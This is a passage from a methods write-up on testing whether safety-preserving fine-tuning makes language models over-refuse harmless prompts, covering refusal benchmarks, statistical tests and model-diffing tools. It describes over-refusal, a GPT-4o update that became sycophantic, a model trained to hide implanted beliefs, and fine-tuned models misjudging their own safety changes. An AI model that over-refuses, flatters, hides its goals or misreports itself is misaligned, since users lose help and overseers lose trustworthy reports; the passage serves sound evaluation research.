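The table also includes the SafeLoRA test by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, which included the original model but used only harmful prompts. It omits the study by Taraghi and colleagues, which did not test an anchoring method, and the safety-training experiments, which were designed to add refusals.

| Study | Original's refusals of harmless prompts reported? | Overshoot on harmless prompts |
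|---|---|---|
| Alssum and colleagues | No | Cannot tell |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | No | Cannot tell |
| Kaczér and colleagues | No | Cannot tell |
| Azarbal and colleagues | No | Cannot tell |
| Seth and colleagues | No | Cannot tell, though most protected models refuse more harmful prompts than the original |
| *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* | No, only changes from the fine-tuned model | Not measured, but the largest increases imply it |
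| Han and Takahashi | Yes | Yes for some patches, no for others |

One of the seven studies measured overshoot directly and found it with some patches but not others. The other six don't report the figure needed to tell whether it occurred, although one leaves little doubt that it did in the most extreme cases. The seven studies are too few and too unevenly chosen to show how common overshoot is.

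The missing measurement would take little work because it needs no training. Alssum and colleagues already had the aligned model and three sets of borderline prompts, and Seth and colleagues' library already computes an over-refusal rate.

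## Measuring refusals before and after

A tester who already has the original model, the plain fine-tune and the anchored model can measure overshoot in six steps:

1. Freeze the original model together with its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) and its sampling settings. Use the same prompt and settings for all three models.
2. Choose harmful, borderline and ordinary prompts, plus a set from the domain of the new task.
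3. Fix an equivalence margin for each set before running anything.
4. Run all three models on every prompt, and run the original a second time to get the noise floor, the rate of flips between two runs of the same model.
5. Strip the models' names from the responses, shuffle them and label each one.
6. Count the flips in each direction, by set and by subject, and test the difference against the margin.

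The system prompt needs to stay fixed because changing it can change refusals a lot without any training. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) ran Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 250 harmless questions. The model fully refused 38% of them with its original system prompt and 14% with no system prompt. If a developer plans to ship the fine-tuned model with a new system prompt, the effect of that prompt needs its own comparison. Otherwise the tester may attribute it to the anchor.

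### Choosing the prompts

XSTest is the usual starting point for borderline prompts. Röttger and colleagues wrote its 250 harmless questions by hand, in ten groups of 25. Each group resembles harmful requests in a different way. One uses words with a second, violent meaning, another asks about violence in video games, and others ask for definitions, historical facts or private details of fictional characters. The 200 unsafe prompts are small edits of the safe ones. For example, "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person".

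XSTest's questions are all short, in English and asked without any earlier conversation, and real users are unlikely to ask some of them. GPT-4 fully refused 52% of the questions about fictional characters' private details but only 6.4% of the whole set, so one odd group of questions can account for most of a model's refusals. Röttger and colleagues warn that XSTest can reveal specific weaknesses, but a good score doesn't show that a model does well in general.

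*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) is much larger, with 80,000 harmless prompts in ten categories and a separate set of 600 harmful ones. To build it, Cui and colleagues had a language model write harmful prompts and rewrite each one into five that sound harmful but aren't. Three other models then voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. About 1,000 of the harmless prompts form a hard subset, chosen because several of the largest or newest models of the time refused them.

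Some of these supposedly harmless prompts are harmful. *DDOR* (2026), which describes another way of generating borderline prompts, gives the example of a question in the hard subset about making illicit funds look legitimate in financial records. The filtering is partly responsible. When the voting models flagged a prompt, Cui and colleagues had a lightly moderated model answer it and kept the prompt if the answer was safe, so a harmful question could get in if the model answered it vaguely.

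*OR-Bench* estimates that about 1.8% of its filtered prompts are harmful, assuming an upper limit of 10% before filtering. But 1.8% of 80,000 is about 1,450 prompts, more than the whole hard subset, and selecting prompts that several models refuse tends to pick out the harmful ones. An anchored model that starts refusing these prompts would appear to refuse too much, though it has arguably improved. Reading the prompts before testing can prevent this mistake. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used a manually filtered set of 962 OR-Bench prompts and 214 of XSTest's 250.

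The choice of prompt set also limits how large a change in refusals the test can detect. On the hard subset, Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of prompts and Llama-3.1-70B refused 3.0%. Fine-tuning could barely raise the refusal rate of a model like Claude 2.1 on that subset, or lower that of a model like Llama-3.1-70B. The best set for a comparison is one where the original model refuses some prompts but far from all.

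An over-refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing the prompt set. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of harmless prompts from OR-Bench and 4.2% from XSTest, while Cui and colleagues report 69.3% for OR-Bench's hard subset. The two studies reached different results on whether safer models over-refuse more. Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 across 32 models between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones, but Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 models. So a tester has to measure both.

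No public benchmark covers the fourth set, which has to come from the new task's domain. For the arithmetic tutor, it would include ordinary problems, real off-topic questions from pupils, and borderline ones such as the question about bleach and ammonia. No test prompt in any set should also appear in the anchor data. A model trained on a stored refusal will probably refuse that prompt again, but this doesn't show whether it would refuse similar prompts.

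### Labelling the responses

Röttger and colleagues sort responses into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. A partial refusal mixes the other two, as when a model declines to discuss killing time at an airport but then suggests ways to pass the time there. With the original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. Its refusal rate is therefore 38%, or nearly 60% if partial refusals are included.

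Fine-tuning might turn full refusals into partial ones, or the reverse, so it is safest to label them separately and compare the models twice, counting partial refusals first as refusals and then as answers. If the two results disagree, the change is mostly in the partial refusals, and a tester should report it that way. A response that gives a warning and then everything the user asked for is an answer, while one that gives only the warning is a refusal, even if it never uses the word "cannot". *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* labels such indirect refusals separately and includes them in the over-refusal rate.

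The reason for a refusal also matters, especially after task fine-tuning. *ORFuzz* (2025), which reports a user study of over-refusal, counts a refusal only if the model refused because of safety concerns. If the arithmetic tutor declines a question about the French Revolution because it only does arithmetic, it has become narrower without becoming more cautious. Such responses need their own label, and so does incoherent text, which is neither an answer nor a refusal.

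Few testers can label thousands of responses by hand, so most use software. But the classifiers that researchers use to measure attack success rate (ASR) are unsuitable for borderline prompts. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) explains that a refusal of a harmless prompt is safe content, so a harm classifier such as Meta's Llama Guard will correctly label it "safe" and miss the over-refusal.

Searching for stock phrases like "I cannot" is an easy way to count refusals, and *Beyond Shallow Alignment* cites a study in which the results closely matched human judgments. Röttger and colleagues got mixed results. For Llama 2 with its system prompt, phrase matching counted 48.4% of responses to harmless prompts as refusals, while hand labeling counted 59.6%. For GPT-4, phrase matching counted 13.2% and hand labeling 8.4%. One GPT-4 response miscounted as a refusal was a helpful reply that began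 by saying sorry about the user's dead hamster.

These errors did not change the ranking of the models, which is enough for a leaderboard. A correct ranking is not enough for a before-and-after test, because the errors went in opposite directions for models that phrase refusals differently, and fine-tuning can change a model's phrasing. If the original model refuses with "I cannot" and the anchored model refuses with "Let's get back to our lesson", phrase matching will count fewer refusals even if both models refuse equally often.

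A language model that judges each response can handle varied wording, although GPT-4 missed most partial refusals in Röttger and colleagues' test. Al Hasan and Biswas used judges from two model families, which agreed closely on over-refusal but often disagreed about harmful compliance. Cui and colleagues found gaps of 1.2 and 2.4 percentage points between phrase matching and GPT-4 on two models. Those gaps are small, but they could affect the result of a test with a margin of 2 points.

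Hiding which model wrote each response protects against bias from a judge, human or automated, who expects the anchored model to be cautious. It also helps to have a person read every flip, since there will often be only about a hundred and labelling errors do the most damage when they create false flips. That person also needs to read a random sample of the prompts whose labels stayed the same, because reading only the flips would remove false changes without finding missed ones.

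### Single letters that a judge marked as harmful

Vishnubhotla and colleagues show that automatic judging can fail badly after fine-tuning. They trained two Llama and two Qwen models, of 1 to 8 billion parameters, on five harmless datasets with four LoRA settings each, and saved every model after each of five passes through the data. They tested the models on 1,840 harmful prompts: 440 from SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories of risk; 700 from the BeaverTails evaluation set; 500 more from BeaverTails that GPT-4o had classified as having harmful intent; and the 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest.

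The table gives the percentage of responses that Llama Guard marked as harmful. For each fine-tuned model, it uses the saved version with the highest accuracy on the new task. (The fifth dataset, Alpaca, has no accuracy measure.)

| Model | Original | School mathematics | Advanced science | Multiple-choice science | True-or-false reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
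| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

Training on multiple-choice questions from school science taught the models to reply with a single letter, and they often did so even to harmful requests. Llama Guard marked many of these letters as unsafe, so the fivefold increase in the larger Qwen model's measured harmfulness can't be taken at face value. A Llama model trained on true-or-false questions replied "FALSE" to someone who wanted a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder, and Llama Guard marked that as unsafe too. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suspect that such exchanges were too unlike Llama Guard's training data.

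This error can also make an anchor look better than it is. SafeLoRA's safest setting lowered the smaller Qwen model's harm rate on the same science task from 48.7% to 4.5%. It also made the responses more coherent, so part of that drop presumably came from the model writing sentences again. In a count of refusals on borderline prompts, incoherence would make the model itself look better. Phrase matching doesn't count the letter C as a refusal, so a model that could no longer hold a conversation would seem to have stopped over-refusing.

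Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity, which is high when another language model (they used GPT-2) predicts the text poorly. High perplexity suggests but doesn't prove that text is incoherent, so a tester should read some of the high-perplexity responses. If many are incoherent, refusal rates no longer describe the model well. The researchers suggest rewriting the safety prompts in the format of the new task, which would be multiple-choice questions for this model.

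Even with coherent text, the choice of benchmark could reverse the conclusion about whether fine-tuning made a model safer. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B's harm rate was well below the original model's on SORRY-Bench but higher than the original's on the BeaverTails prompts with harmful intent. Pooling the prompts wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because the overall rate would depend on how many came from each benchmark. It is better to choose the benchmarks in advance and report the results for each one separately.

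The choice of judge also mattered, and a comparison of refusals needs one that measures compliance rather than harm. For models trained on Alpaca, Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared harm rates from Llama Guard with compliance rates from SORRY-Bench's own evaluator. In the smallest Llama model, the harm rate fell between the first and fifth passes through the data, while the compliance rate rose overall.

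They also found that harm generally rose in the first one or two passes and fell later, so tests should use the version that will be deployed. Their SafeLoRA results show how much can depend on how a developer picks that version. On mathematics, the most accurate SafeLoRA version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.8% with a harm rate of 3.2%, while the safest scored 49.7% with a harm rate of 2.5%. The 2.5% is probably slightly too low, because they picked the lowest of up to 20 results and reported it without retesting on new prompts. A tester can avoid this by selecting the version on one set of prompts and measuring its harm rate on another.

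### The noise floor

Two runs of the same model give different responses to some prompts. Most deployed models pick each token partly at random, and the temperature sets how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, but rounding errors in the hardware can still change which token ranks first. A different token near the start can change the whole response.

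In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B twice with the same command on 25,282 benchmark questions, and 1.3% of its answers changed from right to wrong or back. Changing the hardware or the serving software, which in theory makes no difference, raised this to between 2.4% and 2.8%. A tester should therefore run all three models on the same machines with the same software.

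Refusals seem to be less stable. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each temperature, and had a judge label each response as refusing, partly complying or complying. Depending on the model, 5% to 12% of prompts got more than one label at temperature 0, and 13% to 24% did at temperature 1. These figures count any disagreement among five runs, so two runs would disagree less often. They also include some noise from the judge, which alone accounted for at least 9 of one model's 81 unstable prompts at temperature 0.

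The total refusal rate can stay almost constant while individual prompts flip between refusal and compliance. When Cui and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 1, Llama-2-7B's refusal rate on the hard subset fell only from 87.4% to 85.5%. Stability also varies by topic. In Larsen's more detailed study of one Llama model, requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable and requests about self-harm the most stable. Borderline prompts probably have a higher noise floor than clearly harmful ones, so the tester has to measure the noise floor separately for each set.

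One response per prompt is usually enough at a temperature of zero. Larsen found that a single response from the Llama model matched the majority label 98.7% of the time at that setting. At a temperature of 1, the match rate fell to 90.3%, and using three responses raised it only to about 95%. If the deployed model will run at a high temperature, a tester should collect several responses per prompt from every model and compare the majority labels.

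Running the anchored model twice is also worthwhile, because a noise floor measured only on the original model may be too low. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeated the same safety test five times on each of several models and found that results generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

### Counting flips

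Suppose a tester runs 1,000 borderline prompts. The original refuses 80 and the anchored model refuses 110.

| | Anchored model refuses | Anchored model answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original refuses | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Original answers | 62 | 858 | 920 |
| Total | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

The 906 prompts on which the models agree say nothing about which of them refuses more often, so only the 94 flips matter. If both models had the same true refusal rate, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, measures how far the split is from even. With $b$ prompts newly refused and $c$ newly answered, the statistic is

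$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(62-32)^2}{62+32}=\frac{900}{94}\approx 9.6.$$

If the true rates were equal, a value at least this large would turn up about twice in a thousand tests ($p\approx0.002$). So the anchored model does refuse more of these prompts.

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* recommends the version of the test above or the mid-*p* variant over the exact conditional version, which is less likely to detect a real difference. Kübler and colleagues use an exact one-sided test because they look only for models that have become worse, but a preservation test has to be two-sided.

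The size of the change matters more than the *p*-value. Let $n$ be the number of prompts. The difference is $d=(b-c)/n=0.030$, or 3.0 percentage points, and its standard error is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{(b+c)/n-d^2}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.094-0.0009}{1000}}\approx 0.0096.$$

The 95% interval is $d\pm1.96\,\text{SE}$, or about 1.1 to 4.9 points. With a margin of 2 points, the tester has not shown preservation, because the true rise could easily be 3 or 4 points. The tester has not shown that the rise exceeds the margin either, because the interval includes values between 1.1 and 2. The result supports saying that the model overshot, but it doesn't settle whether the overshoot is small enough to ignore.

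The anchored model could also refuse 80 prompts but share only 20 of those refusals with the original. It would then refuse 60 prompts that the original answered and answer 60 that the original refused. The totals would be identical and McNemar's statistic would be zero, even though the outcome changed for 12% of the prompts.

Something similar happens with real models. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, introduced the count of flips after noticing this effect in compressed models, which store their weights less precisely to save memory. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 1,707 published comparisons of compressed models with their originals. In 145 of them the two accuracy scores were exactly equal, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 17% of the answers changed from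 right to wrong and another 17% from wrong to right.

Kübler and colleagues object to judging a model by its flip rate. In their tests, two compressed versions of one model had flip rates of 8.7% and 9.0%, but only the second had become less accurate. They also argue that flips happen without any change to the model, so there is no principled baseline to test against. The first objection is weaker for refusals, because swapping one right answer for another leaves overall accuracy unchanged, but a change in the subjects a model refuses matters.

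The second run of the original model can serve as the baseline. If the anchored model behaved just like the original, it would disagree with the first run about as often as the second run does. In the example with 60 flips each way, suppose the second run flips 30 prompts, 15 of which are also among the anchored model's 120. Then 105 prompts flip only for the anchored model and 15 only for the repeat. McNemar's test on these counts gives $90^2/120=67.5$, far beyond what chance would explain. A tester who wants to claim that the model still refuses the same prompts, and not just the same number, should also set a margin for how far the flip rate may exceed the noise floor.

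Finally, sorting the flips by subject can reveal changes in particular categories, but checking many categories produces false alarms. With ten independent categories and a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Kübler and colleagues address the same problem across benchmarks by simulating a coin toss for every flip and estimating how often chance alone would produce an imbalance as large as the worst one observed. A simpler option is to retest any suspicious category on new prompts.

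### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose the tester had used only 250 prompts and found 15 newly refused and 8 newly answered. The rise is 2.8 points, almost the same as before, but McNemar's statistic is now 2.1 and $p$ is about 0.14, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. With few enough prompts, that would be true of almost any two models. The 95% interval runs from −0.9 to 6.5 points, so the data are compatible both with no change and with a near doubling of the refusal rate.

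In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) describes this as a common mistake in psychology and explains the standard remedy. The researcher first decides on the smallest difference that would matter, then uses two one-sided tests to try to show that the true difference is smaller. With a margin of 2 points, the anchored model passes only if one test rules out that it refuses at least 2 points more than the original and the other rules out that it refuses at least 2 points less. With the usual 5% threshold for each test, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −2 and 2.

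In the first example, the 90% interval is 1.4 to 4.6, so the model fails. In the example with 60 flips each way, the interval is −1.8 to 1.8, so the model passes. That result is correct for the totals, but the flips cancel out in them, so the flip count has to be reported too.

That pass was lucky, however. With 1,000 prompts and a 12% flip rate, a model whose true refusal rate hasn't changed at all has only a 14% chance of passing. The number of prompts needed for a good chance depends on the margin $m$ and the flip rate $f$. Singh gives the formula

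$$n=\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{m}\right)^2 f,$$

which comes to 1,855 prompts for a 2-point margin and a 12% flip rate. Singh describes this as giving 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero. But 0.842 gives each one-sided test an 80% chance, and both have to succeed, so the chance of passing is only about 60%. For a true 80%, the 0.842 has to become 1.282, which raises the requirement to about 2,570. The table uses the corrected value.

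| Flip rate | 1-point margin | 2-point margin | 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,280 | 1,070 | 170 |
| 12% | 10,280 | 2,570 | 410 |
| 20% | 17,130 | 4,280 | 690 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed. XSTest's 250 harmless prompts are too few for a 2-point margin unless fewer than 4% of them flip, even if the observed difference is zero. OR-Bench has enough prompts, but Cui and colleagues rewrote each harmful prompt into five, so some are similar and will tend to flip together. This makes the effective sample size smaller than the number of prompts, and the real interval wider than the formula gives.

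These figures also assume that the true difference is zero. If the anchored model refuses 1 percentage point more often, which a 2-point margin allows, an 80% chance of passing at a 12% flip rate takes about 7,400 prompts. The two-sided criterion also requires the model to pass on harmful, borderline and ordinary prompts. If a perfectly preserved model has an independent 80% chance of passing each test, it passes all three only about half the time, so it is worth planning for more than 80% on each. A small pilot run will give an estimate of the flip rate.

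To save effort, Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping questions on which the original model's result never changes over repeated attempts with some randomness. This removed almost half of one large benchmark while keeping most of the flips. It is somewhat risky for refusals, because an anchor could make the model refuse some of the dropped prompts, which the original always answered. Dropping prompts on which the models agree also raises the percentage of flips even if their number stays the same, so the tester should trim the set before fixing the margin.

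Someone has to decide how large a margin is acceptable, because statistics can't settle that. If a tutor gets 10,000 borderline questions a month, a rise of 2 percentage points means 200 more refusals. The margin has to be set before the results are in, because afterwards it is too easy to pick one just wide enough to pass. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found that none had stated a margin in advance.

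### Several training runs

All of these tests treat the anchored model as fixed. They check whether this particular model refuses as often as the original, which is what a developer needs to know before deploying it. A claim about the anchoring method must also account for randomness in training. The random seed determines things like the order of the examples and the starting values of LoRA's added matrices, so a different seed gives a different model.

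Fraser and colleagues measured how much the random seed can matter by fine-tuning two small models on two harmless datasets, five times each, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, the share of SORRY-Bench's harmful prompts that the model answered ranged from 73% to 82% across runs. Part of that gap comes from randomness in the responses, which they sampled at a temperature of 0.7. But a 9-point range is several times larger than a typical margin, and adding more prompts wouldn't remove the part due to training.

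Comparisons between methods are especially fragile. Singh compared two ways of compressing a model, both of which use a small sample of text for calibration. Changing only the sample reversed which method scored higher in five of eight comparisons. Two anchoring methods whose results differ by a point or two could easily switch rank in the same way.

The remedy is to train the anchored model and the plain fine-tune several times each, using the same seeds for both, and compare every run with the original. Suppose five anchored runs refuse 0.5, 1.5, 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0 points more borderline prompts than the original. The average rise is 2.5 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 4.3 based on the variation between runs. With a 2-point margin, two of the five runs would look like preservation, and a developer who trained only once might have got either of them.

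## Searching for changes no benchmark was built to catch

A model can change a lot without refusing anything new. Suppose a pupil asks the arithmetic tutor why it is dangerous to mix bleach and ammonia. The original model explains that the mixture gives off chloramine, a toxic gas, and tells the pupil to get into fresh air. The anchored model warns the pupil twice, adds that safety is everyone's responsibility, suggests asking an adult and explains the chemistry in half a sentence. Neither model refuses, so a test of refusals would miss the change even if it affected every borderline prompt.

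Testers can write a test for a change they suspect, such as moralising, but fine-tuning can also shift a model's tone, hedging or willingness to recommend one option in ways they haven't thought to test. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) cites an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o overly sycophantic. An open-ended comparison with the previous version could hypothetically have revealed this before the release. Researchers call such comparisons model diffing. Some methods need only the two models' answers, while others need their token probabilities or internal activations.

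### Proposing differences and testing them blind

The most careful procedure that works from answers alone comes from Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. It starts with a large bank of prompts grouped by topic. They used three banks: statements from 135 categories of personality and belief, 817 questions about common misconceptions, and about 23,700 sentence openings from Wikipedia. The first bank was already sorted. They grouped the other two by turning each prompt into a vector and clustering the vectors, which gave 15 groups of questions and 50 of sentence openings.

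Both models answer the same prompts with the same sampling settings, and the tester splits each group's prompts into two parts. For each group, a strong language model (GPT-5 in the study) reads 20 answers from each model to prompts in the first part, then writes a hypothesis of up to 100 words about how the two sets of answers differ.

The second part of the prompts tests the hypothesis. A cheaper model, the discriminator, reads the hypothesis and one held-out answer without knowing which model wrote it. It then gives a score from 0 to 100 for how well the answer fits the description of the first model. The quality of the hypothesis is the AUC, the chance that an answer from the first model outscores one from the second:

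$$\text{AUC}=\Pr(s_1>s_2)+\tfrac12\Pr(s_1=s_2),$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the scores of randomly chosen answers from each model. A useless hypothesis has an AUC of about 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. A Mann–Whitney test turns the AUC into a *p*-value.

To limit false alarms across so many hypotheses, Pope and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the $M$ *p*-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

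$$p_{(i)}\le\frac{i}{M}\times 0.05.$$

It accepts that hypothesis and all those before it. If only one of the 135 hypotheses passes, its *p*-value must be below 0.0004, but if 40 pass, the fortieth can have a *p*-value as high as about 0.015. The procedure aims to keep the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted hypotheses to 5%, or about two in 40.

Finally, GPT-5 lists the recurring themes in the accepted hypotheses. The calls to commercial models cost about $0.09 per hypothesis, so a search over all three banks costs roughly $18, not counting the compute needed to generate the answers.

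### Planted personas and real side effects

To check that the procedure works, Pope and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with the same model instructed to answer as a certain kind of person. They tried 36 personas, including a narcissist, a Buddhist and an opponent of immigration, with four runs each. For each persona, they looked only at hypotheses from prompts about the other 35. In every run, at least one hypothesis identified the assigned persona, and on average 65% of the prompt groups produced one that did.

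The 65% is the more informative figure, because a run had up to 35 chances to produce a match. The model that judged the matches also agreed with one human rater on only 77% of a sample and with another on 83%, although the two humans agreed with each other no more often. A persona is also easy to find, because it affects nearly every answer. The average AUC in this test was 0.94. Beliefs that affect few answers were harder to find. Only 42% of prompt groups revealed the view that abortion should be illegal, which appeared mainly when the prompt touched on a related subject.

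Pope and colleagues then examined three Llama models with real modifications. The first had been trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. They had edited ten facts directly in the weights of the second, and other researchers had trained the third to forget Harry Potter. The table gives the average number of accepted hypotheses over three runs.

| Modification | Personality and belief (of 135) | Sentence openings (of 50) | Misconceptions (of 15) |
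|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The distilled model reasoned step by step, as expected. It also rejected harmful ideas more consistently than the starting model and was more favourable to human oversight. Pope and colleagues suggest that it picked up these attitudes from DeepSeek-R1 along with the reasoning. The starting model often went off topic and took on invented personas, so its poor prompt-following may explain part of the difference.

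Knowledge editing is the closest of the three to what an anchor might do, because nobody intended it to affect the model's dispositions. On a standard test that compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", the edited model's results changed by only about 0.015 on average. But its free-form answers often drifted toward Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. One of the ten edits had changed an eighteenth-century theatre director's place of death to Tirana, the Albanian capital. The edited model also tended to treat ordinary prompts as psychological questionnaires, and it more often endorsed dominance or justified harm.

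The unlearned model showed no detectable change on the personality and belief prompts. On the sentence openings, many of which concern named people, it left more blanks and made more factual errors. The differences were mild, with no AUC above 0.644. A tester who used only the personality prompts would have missed these differences, so the choice of prompts matters as much here as it does for refusals.

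### How far to trust an accepted hypothesis

An accepted hypothesis helps to tell the models apart, but some of its clauses may still be wrong. Hypotheses often combine several differences, and one clause that separates the models well can be enough for the whole description to be accepted. If a hypothesis for the edited model mentions both questionnaires and a greater willingness to deceive, the discriminator could accept it based on the questionnaires alone. The themes have no statistical test of their own. A tester who cares about one clause should therefore test it separately.

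The number of accepted hypotheses also depends on the discriminator. For knowledge editing, the average across the three banks was 29.3 with the Qwen model used in the main study, 14.0 with a Gemini model and 16.7 with GPT-5 nano. All three discriminators ranked the modifications in the same order by AUC, so the counts are better for comparing modifications than for measuring how much any one model changed.

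Small changes are easy to miss. If a habit such as closing with a moral remark becomes 10 percentage points more common, a discriminator that detects only that habit, and does so perfectly, raises the AUC only from 0.50 to 0.55. Pope and colleagues used between 80 and 400 blind judgements per hypothesis. By their planning formula, an 80% chance of detecting an AUC of 0.55 at the strictest threshold requires about 2,400, or fewer if many scores are tied.

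Two of their default settings would also hide some of the changes that matter most in an anchored model. They instruct GPT-5 to focus on content more than style, which steers it away from tone and hedging. They also cut answers off at 112 tokens, so a lecture at the end of a long answer would never reach the discriminator. Both settings are easy to change, though longer answers cost more.

### Reading two answers side by side

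A discriminator that is given one answer at a time is poorly suited to detecting rare behaviours. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a judge read both models' responses to each prompt and decide which one showed the proposed behaviour more strongly, or whether neither did. They report how often the behaviour appears and, when it does, how often the model that shows it more strongly is the one the hypothesis predicted.

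One of their tests used a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that this model gave harmful advice applied to only 17 of 500 held-out prompts (3.4%), but it identified the right model on all 17, which would be very unlikely by chance. If the original model never gave harmful advice, a test on single answers would give an AUC of about 0.52, and Pope and colleagues' procedure would almost certainly miss a difference that small.

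Kempf and colleagues compared two ways of generating the hypotheses, neither of which needs access to the internals of the models under test. In the simpler one, a language model lists the differences between each pair of responses, software clusters the lists, and a language model summarises each cluster. In the other, a separate "reader" model processes all the responses, and a network called a sparse autoencoder breaks the reader's activations into many features, few of which are active at once. The features that are active more often for one model's text become the candidate hypotheses.

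The two methods did about equally well on held-out prompts, but the simpler one gave more useful descriptions. When a new version of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite began using more tables, the simpler method described tables that organise information, while the autoencoder method described pipe and hyphen characters. Only the simpler method detected that the Qwen model's average response had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. The simpler method seems the better one to try first for tone and moralising.

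Neither method found the planted behaviour in a Gemma model trained to assume that its user was female. Both did detect shorter, poorer answers and occasional breakdowns, which were real side effects of the training. Kempf and colleagues later checked the responses and found that the model never stated the assumption on their 1,000 prompts. The prompts came from real chatbot conversations, and few gave the model any reason to state it.

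### Reading probabilities and activations

Token probabilities can reveal a tendency that hasn't yet changed the answers. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same ordinary web text and subtract their logits. For a token $v$ after the text $x$, the difference is

$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{ft}}(x)-\ell^v_0(x).$$

At each position, the method picks the tokens whose logits rose most, then counts how often it picked each token across the whole text. Good defaults are 1,000 texts, the first 30 positions of each, and 100 tokens per position. The method needs logits from both models and a shared tokenizer, which a model and its fine-tune normally have.

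Kocher and colleagues tried it on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained on 52 false beliefs about what AI scoring systems reward. One was that they reward adding chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs. The top tokens, including "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin", related to at least a third of the 52. Using Spanish or multilingual text revealed the belief that scoring systems reward colour words in Spanish answers.

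A list of tokens shows which subjects have become more prominent, but not what the model now does with them. For an anchored model, a rise in words like "however", "important" and "professional" would suggest more hedging, but a tester would have to read the answers to confirm it.

Activations can show even more, but only someone with the model's weights can read them. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) measured the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, averaged over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. The researchers translated that difference into words and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate its effect. An AI investigator that had these results and could ask the models five questions identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of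 33 narrowly trained models. Without the results, it did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

The method may work less well on models trained with replay. When Minder and colleagues added just one general text for every ten training examples, the trace became much weaker. With equal amounts of each, their investigator did poorly in every setting. Alssum and colleagues replayed one stored refusal for every twenty mathematics problems. Refusals are much more uniform than general text, so they might weaken the trace of the task less, or leave a trace of their own. In Kocher and colleagues' tests, Diff Mining did better than activation differences at every mixture, so it is the safer first choice for these models.

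Crosscoders, which learn one set of features shared by two models, take more work because the tester has to train them. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adapted them to narrow fine-tuning. Across ten specially trained models, the adapted version beat methods based on sparse autoencoders but only matched the other methods.

The best reason to examine a model's activations is that they can show a change its answers don't. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful. With reasoning switched on, the model's answers looked the same as those of a model trained on correct advice until more than three quarters of the data was harmful. But its activations shifted steadily as the harmful share grew, and so did its answers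 when Kaplan switched reasoning off. A tester without access to activations can at least run the comparison with reasoning both on and off.

### Asking the model what changed

Kaplan argues against the easier method of asking the fine-tuned model how it has changed, because its answer would come from the same weights that may have changed. The evidence supports him. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) measured safety changes in 213 publicly available fine-tunes, many of them trained for tasks unrelated to safety, and then asked the models whether they had become safer, riskier or neither on a given subject. Depending on the model family and the test, the models answered correctly 13% to 32% of the time, worse than guessing at random.

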